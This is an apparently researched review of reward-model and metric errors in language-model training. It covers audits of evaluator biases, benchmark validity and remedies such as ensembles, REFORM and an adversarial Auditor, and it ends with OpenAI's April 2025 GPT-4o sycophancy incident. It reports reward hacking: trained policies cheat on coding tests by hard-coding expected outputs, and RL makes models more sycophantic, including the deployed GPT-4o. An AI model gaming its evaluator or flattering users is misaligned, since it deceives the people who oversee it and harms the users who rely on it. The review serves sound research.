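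Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation model's training data, which made such sentences easy for it to produce. They suspect that BLEURT scores these sentences highly for a related reason, since its own training examples came from similar translation data.

The damage depended on the setting. In all three directions into English, training on BLEURT also raised COMET scores. Training on COMET was steadier. From English into German, it lowered BLEU by 15% but produced nothing like the hotel review. COMET's weakness with numbers and BLEURT's high scores for hotel reviews are different faults, and a test designed to find one would probably miss the other. Best-of-n would probably have missed the hotel review too, because a translation model that hadn't been trained on BLEURT would almost never produce it for an unrelated sentence.

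### Metrics that have taken part in training

Both experiments used a check that was independent of the audited metric, such as comparing the numbers or reading the output. Developers often use a second metric instead. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied metric interference, their term for tuning and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones.

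In one experiment, a translation model with 7 billion parameters produced 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence. When COMET was used to choose among them, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but BLEURT fell slightly and chrF, which compares short strings of characters with a reference, dropped from 43.2 to 39.8. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for about 63% of sentences. Much of the distortion came from the roughly one third of sentences where COMET rose and chrF fell.

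The distortion also affected related metrics. Choosing translations with BLEURT inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than choosing with COMET itself. Selecting with LLM judges had a similar effect. In Chinese-to-English translation, choosing outputs with Prometheus 2, an open judge model, raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET and chrF scores fell.

A public competition in 2024 showed the practical effect. Automatic metrics ranked Tower-v2, which had used COMET to choose its translations, first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. Pombal and colleagues then tested whether two newer learned metrics would have compared Tower-v2 with its rivals more accurately. Both agreed with human rankings slightly less than COMET did (0.820 and 0.822 against 0.828, where 1 is perfect). Estimating a corrected COMET score from several other metrics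 raised agreement a little, from 0.678 to 0.685, on comparisons between the strongest systems.

Optimising less strongly for a metric did less harm. When the researchers used CometKiwi only to pick 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, the resulting model scored better on all nine measures, including BLEU, than one trained on random examples. This fits the claim that moderate optimisation helps. But each model trained on filtered data also tended to score best on the metric used to select that data, which made it hard to tell which filter was best.

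### Biases in reward models and LLM judges

Auditors usually test reward models and judges on pairs of answers that differ in one respect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, one from 2023 based on a small network called DeBERTa and four recent ones with high benchmark scores. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four other reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then asked three people to compare the versions in 100 pairs per feature.

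**Length.** Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without becoming less correct. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the ordinary right answers 171 and the padded right answers 477. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the ordinary answers but usually scored the right answer higher once it was padded. Several of the newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, tended to mark down right answers for being long. But in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the wordier version still won 60% of the time, so a developer can't assume which direction the bias will take.

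**Format.** Versions with lists won 89.5% of comparisons. This win rate doesn't measure the size of the bonus for lists, because even a bonus of 0.01 points would win every comparison between otherwise equal answers. The training data give a better idea of the size. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. If a reward model fit that preference using structure alone, the Bradley-Terry formula would give a bonus of about 0.64 points. With β at 0.2, the optimal policy would then raise the share of structured answers from, say, 20% to 86%.

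This preference may not be an error, since people in the test also liked the lists, and reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The average disagreement across all five features was 39.4%.

**Confidence.** Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. A right answer should score higher without the hedge than with it, but either version should score higher than a wrong answer. When only the right answer contained the hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the one without the hedge. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, human raters overlooked errors in assertive answers, so people's choices may be one source of this bias.

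**Sycophancy.** The same audit added a suggested answer to the user's question. It counted only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so following a wrong suggestion meant abandoning an answer it had already scored highest:

| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Followed a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | 30.8% | 89.3% |
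| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The DeBERTa model followed right and wrong suggestions about equally often. The three Skywork models were trained the same way, yet they followed wrong suggestions at rates from 24% to 43%, so the rate depends on the underlying language model as well as the preference data.

In a related test, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three LLM judges chose the excessively agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The study's reward models chose it at close to the human rate. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

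**A model's own text.** Studies from 2024, which Pombal and colleagues cite, found that LLM judges tend to favour text from their own model family. Fein and colleagues looked for a similar bias in reward models. They estimated how closely each of 4,800 answers matched a language model's style by calculating how much more probable the answer was under that model than under nine others. The correlation between this measure and reward could be positive or negative. Its average size was about 0.1, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how answers ranked, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. The effect is mostly small, but it could still matter because a policy can shift the style of every answer it writes. The question is especially relevant to systems like DeepSeek-V4, where the judge and the policy are the same model.

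**Values from pretraining.** *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced one kind of bias in reward models to the language models they are built on. The researchers ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. Earlier work used this method to compare two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom".

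Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The same pattern appeared in the word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models, before any preference training. When the researchers trained new reward models from both families on identical data, the difference persisted. Scores for single words are weak evidence of how strongly such a preference affects the scores of full answers. Still, collecting better human comparisons may not remove every bias, since some biases exist before preference training.

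These audits measure what an evaluator rewards, but a policy trained with that evaluator may or may not learn to exploit its preferences. Fein and colleagues did not train policies on their reward models. In the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, training did amplify habits that earned extra reward, such as heavy formatting.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Developers choosing a reward model usually check its benchmark score before they look at individual biases. A typical benchmark contains pairs of answers to the same prompt and measures how often the reward model scores the better answer higher. RewardBench, released in 2024, became the most widely used. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained on those models.

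Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, investigated why such scores predict so little. They chose mathematics because the true reward is simply whether the answer is right. For each of 14 reward models, they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 answers per problem and plotted the reward model's score and the true accuracy against the amount of optimisation. Their measure of overoptimisation is

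γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true curve)

A value of 0 means that the score tracks accuracy perfectly. This measure predicted the results of reinforcement learning fairly well, with an r² above 0.7, meaning that it accounted for more than 70% of the variation between reward models. But it required scoring more than 500,000 answers per reward model, so the researchers looked for a cheaper benchmark that would predict γ. They tried 16 designs, including these:

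| Right answers in each item | Wrong answers in each item | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One written by a person | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| The person's solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The person's solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 |
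| The person's solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The top row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, which predicted almost nothing. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and skipped steps, while machine-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model could tell many of them apart without checking the mathematics. Rewriting the human solutions removed this clue. Adding wrong answers from many models helped further, but restyling a single wrong answer did not.

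The test designs that worked best resemble optimisation. Ranking one right answer above nine wrong ones is much the same task as best-of-10 sampling, where one overrated answer is enough to spoil the result. The usual pairwise test measures only the reward model's average accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also found that a benchmark can fit γ too closely. One design had an r² of about 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for reinforcement learning, where another design reached 0.83. They recommend using γ to check benchmarks rather than as a design target. The figures are based on only 14 reward models. In smaller tests on code and safety, the multiple-answer design predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench did, though the evidence for safety was weak.

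A newer benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), already uses one right answer and three wrong ones for most of its prompts. The researchers tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and best-of-16 results on mathematics, coding and other tasks. The score was less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. When they trained policies with 17 of the reward models, very low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies of similar quality.

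Some reward models with top scores barely improved the policy because they came from a different line of models than the policy. Performance also fell when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe for a good reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

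A high total score is also a poor measure of particular biases. The Skywork Llama model from the sycophancy table had the top RewardBench 2 score, 84.1, but it followed wrong suggestions more often than its Qwen counterpart of the same size, which scored 78.4.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap between selection and training in a simulation. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then used each in turn as the gold evaluator for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. These reward models differed only in random label errors, so accuracy may predict outcomes less well for real reward models with systematic biases.

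The simulation also gives a reason for the gap. The most informative tests compared middling answers with poor ones for best-of-n, but excellent answers with middling ones for reinforcement learning, because training moves the policy into the range where most answers are good. Taking the test answers from the policy's own starting model did not consistently improve prediction, which is a little surprising because the match between reward model and policy mattered so much in the other study. A starting model's answers may be a poor guide to what it will write after training.

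Gehrmann's complaint that benchmark scores correlate poorly with the quality of trained models is therefore fair for the older designs but too harsh for the newer ones, at least when developers use best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, developers can use the scores to rule out the worst evaluators but not to identify the best.

### Optimisation as a form of audit

These results are an argument against requiring developers to understand an evaluator's biases before they optimise against it, because without optimising they may never discover the errors that matter most. COMET passed a direct test with swapped numbers, but its weakness became obvious when it was used to choose among 100 translations. The hotel review came to light only because someone trained a model on BLEURT. The benchmarks that predict best are those that most resemble a small optimisation run. Amrhein and Sennrich, who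 called for understanding biases first, similarly suggest that developers of metrics routinely search for biases by using the metric to choose translations.

The reply doesn't apply to every bias. Paired answers revealed the preferences about length, hedging and agreement with users, and scoring single words revealed the difference between "Love" and "Freedom". Neither test required training a policy on those evaluators first. But paired tests can find only what somebody thinks to test, and an auditor would be unlikely to think of the hotel review. Several items on the usual list are there because people first noticed them in trained models.

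How much an optimisation audit reveals depends on how strongly it optimises against the evaluator. Choosing the best of 100 answers moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most about 3.6. Reinforcement learning often moves it much further, and can lead the model to commonly produce outputs that it almost never wrote at the start. One of the biases planted in CHERRL went unexploited for more than 450 training steps. An audit that finds no problems under light optimisation is therefore reassuring only about light optimisation. To learn more, developers would have to train a test policy at least as far as they intend to train the real one.

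Using a small test policy would keep the compute for this manageable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores for policies of two sizes, which suggests that a small policy could stand in for a larger one. But the same evaluator had very different effects on Llama and Qwen policies in experiments by Liu and colleagues, and BLEURT failed for translation from English into German but not from German into English. The test policy should therefore at least come from the same model family as the real one and work on the same tasks.

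The auditor also needs a way to recognise the errors. A program can compare numbers, and anyone who reads German can spot a misplaced hotel review. Invented statistics that persuade attentive raters are much harder to catch, and a related evaluator may overrate the same outputs because of metric interference. Without an independent check, an auditor running an optimisation audit might conclude that the policy has improved.

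Such an audit also avoids the lasting habits that worry the cautious side, because developers can delete the test policy and train the real one from the original starting point. The two sides could therefore agree to optimise early, provided nobody deploys the first model trained this way. They would still disagree about how many errors a developer must find and fix before training the model people will use.

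## Trials of ways to correct or restrain the evaluator

Developers who know or suspect that an evaluator makes errors can limit how far the policy moves, combine several evaluators, retrain the evaluator on its mistakes, or subtract a known bias from its score. The case for optimising now depends on these measures working in time and preserving most of the benefit of training.

### Restraining the policy

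The KL penalty is applied without identifying the evaluator's errors, so it limits good changes along with bad ones. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Reinforcement learning without a penalty raised the model's helpfulness score from 44.8 to 79.2, but it also raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6% on a test of whether models keep to a correct answer when the user disagrees. With a KL penalty, sycophancy rose to 53.8% and helpfulness to 70.1. The penalty therefore prevented about 41% of the increase in sycophancy, but also about 26% of the increase in helpfulness.

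Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that early stopping has much the same effect as a KL penalty. But developers can't tell from the evaluator's score when to stop. In the runs by Beigi and colleagues, the score and true performance diverged soonest when a policy learned to cheat on coding tests, and only after long training when it learned to agree with users. A developer who trained one policy on both kinds of task would have to stop before the cheating began and lose later gains in helpfulness.

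Another option is to cap the score or squeeze it into a fixed range. If every score lies between 0 and 1, optimal training under the standard objective can multiply the odds of any kind of answer by at most e^(1/β). With β at 0.2, the limit is about 148, so a useless phrase that starts in one answer in 10,000 can't spread to more than 1.5% of answers, however highly the evaluator rates it. The same limit applies to excellent answers that start out equally rare. With β at 0.05, the limit is about 500 million, which offers no practical protection.

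A cap also affects a good answer and an exploit equally if they have the same score. In one analysis by Beigi and colleagues, 32 of the sycophancy-task answers that scored above 0.85 were genuine and 74 were exploits. In the coding task, 2 were genuine and 303 were exploits.

### Combining several evaluators

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. If they make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them will usually get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

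combined score = average − λ · variance

Suppose four reward models give an answer 1 point and a fifth wrongly gives it 6. The average is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the penalised average with λ at 0.5 is 0. A second answer that all five score at 1.8 would lose to the first on the plain average but beat it on both the lowest score and the penalised average.

The experiment repeated the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with open models. It used a gold evaluator with 7 billion parameters and five small reward models. The reward models shared a pretrained base and differed only in their random seeds. In one version, the researchers reversed a quarter of the gold evaluator's labels to imitate disagreement between people.

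In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average for a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented overoptimisation completely, but averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the remainder without noticeably lowering the final gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the score considerably.

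Randomly reversed labels are an easy test for an ensemble because they don't teach all its members the same false preference, which human comparisons can do. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons of chatbot answers and Reddit summaries, and also trained some models to judge whether summaries were factual. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

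Within each group, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. Yet two reward models with different pretraining gave their top score to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Scores from reward models that shared a pretrained base agreed more, and these models tended to overrate the same answers.

The choice of ensemble members affected the results. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries, ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining beat the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with a shared base and 85.3% for single reward models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which may have inflated all three win rates. Ensembles also did better when judged by PaLM 2, a separate language model, but its judgments revealed more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement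 learning.

Reward models with different pretraining still shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that policies learned from ensembles as well as from single reward models. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data, but in about half of the policy's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write summaries that were hard to get wrong because they were short and contained few numbers. Penalizing disagreement between reward models can't prevent these habits if the models agree. The researchers suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in their training data, but that far from those data all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

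*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on the average of a growing ensemble converges on the best policy for the members' shared mean reward, including any bias in that mean. A simple formula shows how quickly the benefit runs out. If the members' errors have the same size and a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging k of them multiplies the typical error by

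√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If their errors are independent, five ensemble members reduce the typical error by 55%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce it by 23%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 29%. This fits the finding by Coste and colleagues that results changed little between four and five members.

Pretraining several language models from scratch is expensive, so developers are tempted to have reward models share as much of one network as possible. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three output layers performed about as well as three separate reward models and needed less training. This design can reduce random errors, but the output layers will probably have many of the same biases because they share the whole network beneath them.

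### Training the evaluator on its own mistakes

The most direct repair is to retrain the reward model on new human comparisons of the current policy's answers. This could correct the habit of writing lists, because the original comparisons contained few lists and so little evidence of how people would react to a policy that uses them half the time. Retraining works only if the raters notice the fault and do not share the bias. The benefit may also be brief, as it was for the proxy that policies overoptimised within 200 steps of every update. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that repeated updates can leave the evaluator and the policy with shared blind spots.

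*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) introduces REFORM, a method that searches for a reward model's mistakes before a policy exploits them. REFORM generates good answers that the reward model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high. To write a good answer, a policy trained on the preference data proposes likely next tokens, and REFORM picks the one with the lowest reward, with some allowance for fluency. To write a bad answer, a policy trained on reversed preferences proposes the tokens, and REFORM picks the one with the highest reward. REFORM keeps a new good answer if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad answer if it scores above the original good one.

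The search covered only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ordered most confidently, because earlier work had found such pairs especially influential. Each of these pairs could produce two new ones, so one dataset grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. Another method, which builds extra pairs from existing answers, used 340,296 pairs.

Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the retrained reward models on answers with padding, repeated phrases, misspelt harmful words or capital letters. Robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, though it dropped slightly for capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another, or by about three and nine pairs out of 512. A Gemini model rated answers from policies trained with the retrained reward models about as readable as before and slightly less harmful.

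REFORM relies on the preference data to define good and bad answers. If people in the data preferred flattery, the trained policy would supply flattering answers as good examples, and retraining would strengthen the bias. Pathmanathan and Huang also point out that the method finds failures without explaining them and cannot find them all.

Beigi and colleagues train a policy, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model by cheating, and a small network, the Auditor, to detect its exploits. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activity just before the final score to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. Its genuine training examples are human-preferred answers that also pass a separate check of quality for the task. Its exploit examples are Hacker answers that score well above the preferred answer and whose internal representation differs from that of the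 rejected answer in an unusual direction. The Hacker's reward falls when the Auditor detects an exploit, so each has to adapt to the other.

The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on a modified reward:

reward = score · A^γ

A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, and γ controls how much the rule lowers the scores of suspicious answers. Beigi and colleagues tested detection on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model's averages were nearly identical, 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the Auditor's were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, an answer with A at 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with A at 0.21 keeps 4%.

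They also compared the method with other remedies on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Cheating means gaming the visible coding tests, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the program, and the last column gives the share of problems solved on hidden tests:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
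| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model with a separate length score (ODIN) | 48.4% | 67.2 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's answers reduced sycophancy and cheating more than averaging several reward models did, so deliberately provoking exploits provides useful data. The Auditor reduced both much further, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

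Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen, so the score multiplied by its estimate is another learned evaluator with fixed errors, which longer or stronger optimisation might also exploit.

The Auditor offered some protection against exploits it had not learned to detect. When trained only on length exploits, it reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. It was less effective when the tasks were less similar. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced cheating on code only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. The method also requires access to the reward model's internal activity, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss failures that come from the preference data.

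### When subtracting one bias creates another

If developers already know a bias, they can estimate how much a feature such as length adds to the score and subtract it:

corrected score = score − g · feature

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can redirect the policy towards another bias. In their main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps on scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per 100 tokens and repeated the training four times at each setting.

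The penalty shortened answers as intended, from an average of 204 tokens without it to 170 at the strongest setting. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, dropped from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, although it was wrong more often. Its confidence also became less informative. The probability that a randomly chosen correct answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

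Without the penalty, reinforcement learning left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues think it discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and already tends to lower reward-model scores. The experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, because having less room to work out an answer might have reduced accuracy directly. It also involved only one small policy and one reward model. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the repair successful.

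The side effects of a length penalty are hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Replies that sided with these people were about 125 characters shorter, which suggests that a preference for short answers could encourage sycophancy. But the length penalty in the training experiment had no clear effect on it. In the comparison by Beigi and colleagues, the reward model with a separate length score reduced sycophancy, though helpfulness fell by 12 points.

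### Why a fixed test cannot certify the repair

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed audit distribution cannot always show whether a bias has been removed or moved elsewhere. In their proof, the evaluator scores an answer by adding its length, confidence and true quality, although only quality matters. These features are uncorrelated in the audit texts, so each unit of length adds 1 point to the score. Subtracting length leaves confidence plus quality, and repeating the audit confirms that the score no longer depends on length.

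The effect on training depends on how the features go together in the starting model's answers. If long answers also tend to be good ones, a reward for length improves quality as a side effect, and removing that reward loses the improvement. For features with a normal distribution and a variance of 1, the exact solution of the standard objective gives

change in a feature = −(its correlation with length) / β

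With β at 1, four starting models lead to four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

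(The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence in the middle two cases, which makes confidence fall. The paper counts a shift in either direction as relocation. Reversing the sign produces the more worrying case, and the argument still holds.)

The audit texts, the original scores, the corrected scores and the true quality of every text are the same in all four cases, so any statistic calculated from them must also be the same. A larger benchmark with more features would not help, nor would knowing the quality of the audit texts perfectly, because the outcome depends on correlations in another set of texts.

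The theorem proves that an audit can fail in this way, but not that most audits do. It also assumes that the audit texts differ from the starting model's answers. If they come from the starting model, a developer who knows β can reweight them to estimate how training would turn out. That estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

Testing the trained policies' outputs can distinguish the four outcomes, which differ only in whether average quality rises and whether another bias shifts. Developers can measure both by comparing a policy trained on the corrected score with one trained on the original. But they still need a reliable measure of quality and a list of biases to check, and biases missing from the list may shift undetected.

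Many tests of reward models measure only how the models rank answers, so they don't detect changes in the size of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but the effect on training is equivalent to doubling β, the weight on the KL penalty. Some of the apparent effect of a correction may therefore come from what is in effect a stronger KL penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts from a set of general instructions, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy dropped by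 3.6 points with one of the reward models. Another published method, from Fein and colleagues, did better and improved results with four of the five.

The team also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these cases the drop appeared only when the team ran its own retests. Another 12 reported that the trained policy had improved but not whether a stated list of other biases had shifted. The remaining 13 did not measure how true quality changed after optimisation. So although some of these methods may work well, none of the 30 works reported enough evidence to certify that a bias was gone. None measured the trained policy's confidence either.

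### What each remedy costs

The remedies differ in what developers need before they start and in what they give up:

| Remedy | Needed beforehand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A suitable weight | Less improvement of every kind |
| Early stopping | An independent measure of quality | Any gains that would have come later |
| Capped score | A suitable range | Rare but excellent answers spread less |
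| Ensemble | Several reward models, preferably with different pretraining | Computation, especially for pretraining |
| Fresh comparisons | Raters who can recognise the error | Human labour in every round |
| REFORM | Preference data without the bias | Up to 2 points of accuracy on ordinary pairs |
| Auditor | Access to the reward model's internals and a check of quality for each task | An additional adversarial training run |
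| Subtracting a bias | The bias and its size | Possible harm elsewhere, such as 15 points of TriviaQA accuracy |

Developers can use a KL penalty or an ensemble before anyone has identified an error, and the two worked well together in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. Both give developers more time to find errors, but the language model can still learn a bias that all the reward models share without moving further than the penalty allows. New comparisons and the Auditor can target such a bias more precisely if somebody can recognise it. As in the tests with human raters, the assumption that developers can repair errors as they appear is weakest for errors that the people who supplied the preference data also make.

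Checking a correction takes additional work. Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to test each one with best-of-n or a short training run, using at least two starting models from different families, and to report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. If quality falls, they recommend subtracting only part of the bias. If a smaller correction improves quality, the full correction went too far. If no amount helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality. Without such tests, a developer who corrects one bias after another may spend each round fixing a problem created by the last.

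## What has happened in deployed models

Researchers who test remedies usually train one small policy against one evaluator. Companies train commercial chatbots on many rewards at once and often change several things between versions, so errors are harder to trace. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two cases in which a reward changed its models in unintended ways.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

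In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. To make an update, staff test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them in a single model. The model first learns from example answers, then goes through reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources, which cover correctness, safety, whether users like the answers, and other qualities. The result depends on both the rewards and the weight given to each.

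The late-April update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company doesn't explain how it turned clicks into scores. Reinforcement learning produces answers that no user has seen, so OpenAI presumably trained a network to predict the clicks. Such a network would closely resemble a reward model, but it would learn from single votes instead of comparisons.

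A thumbs-down is useful feedback because it usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and they often click before they can know whether the advice was good. OpenAI believes that the new reward and the other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen even if the primary reward stays exactly the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while the click reward scores it 1.5 points above. If the click reward has a share w of the total weight, the flattering answer's advantage is

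advantage = 1.5 · w − 1 · (1 − w) = 2.5 · w − 1

A moderate change in the weights can reverse the direction of training. The flattering answer scores 0.25 points lower than the alternative when w is 0.3, and 0.25 points higher when w is 0.5. If β is 0.2, optimal training divides the odds of flattery by about 3.5 in the first case and multiplies them by about 3.5 in the second.

Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Before the release, OpenAI had run several kinds of checks that might have revealed this behaviour.

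The offline tests used fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. However, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet added that work to the release process. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users.

OpenAI also tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn approving clicks, so the trial partly measured what the model had been rewarded for. Pombal and colleagues studied the same problem, called metric interference, in translation, where the shared signal was a learned metric instead of people's clicks.

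Only the expert testers, experienced staff who spend time talking to each new model, noticed anything wrong. Some said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

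The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached all users on Friday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

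The incident is mixed evidence for the argument that developers can repair errors as they appear. OpenAI recognised the fault within days and had an older model ready, but this was only after release, and every quantitative measurement had wrongly favoured the update. Restoring the older model removed the whole update, so it did not show which change was responsible. OpenAI describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The click reward is a plausible cause, but no published experiment isolates its effect.

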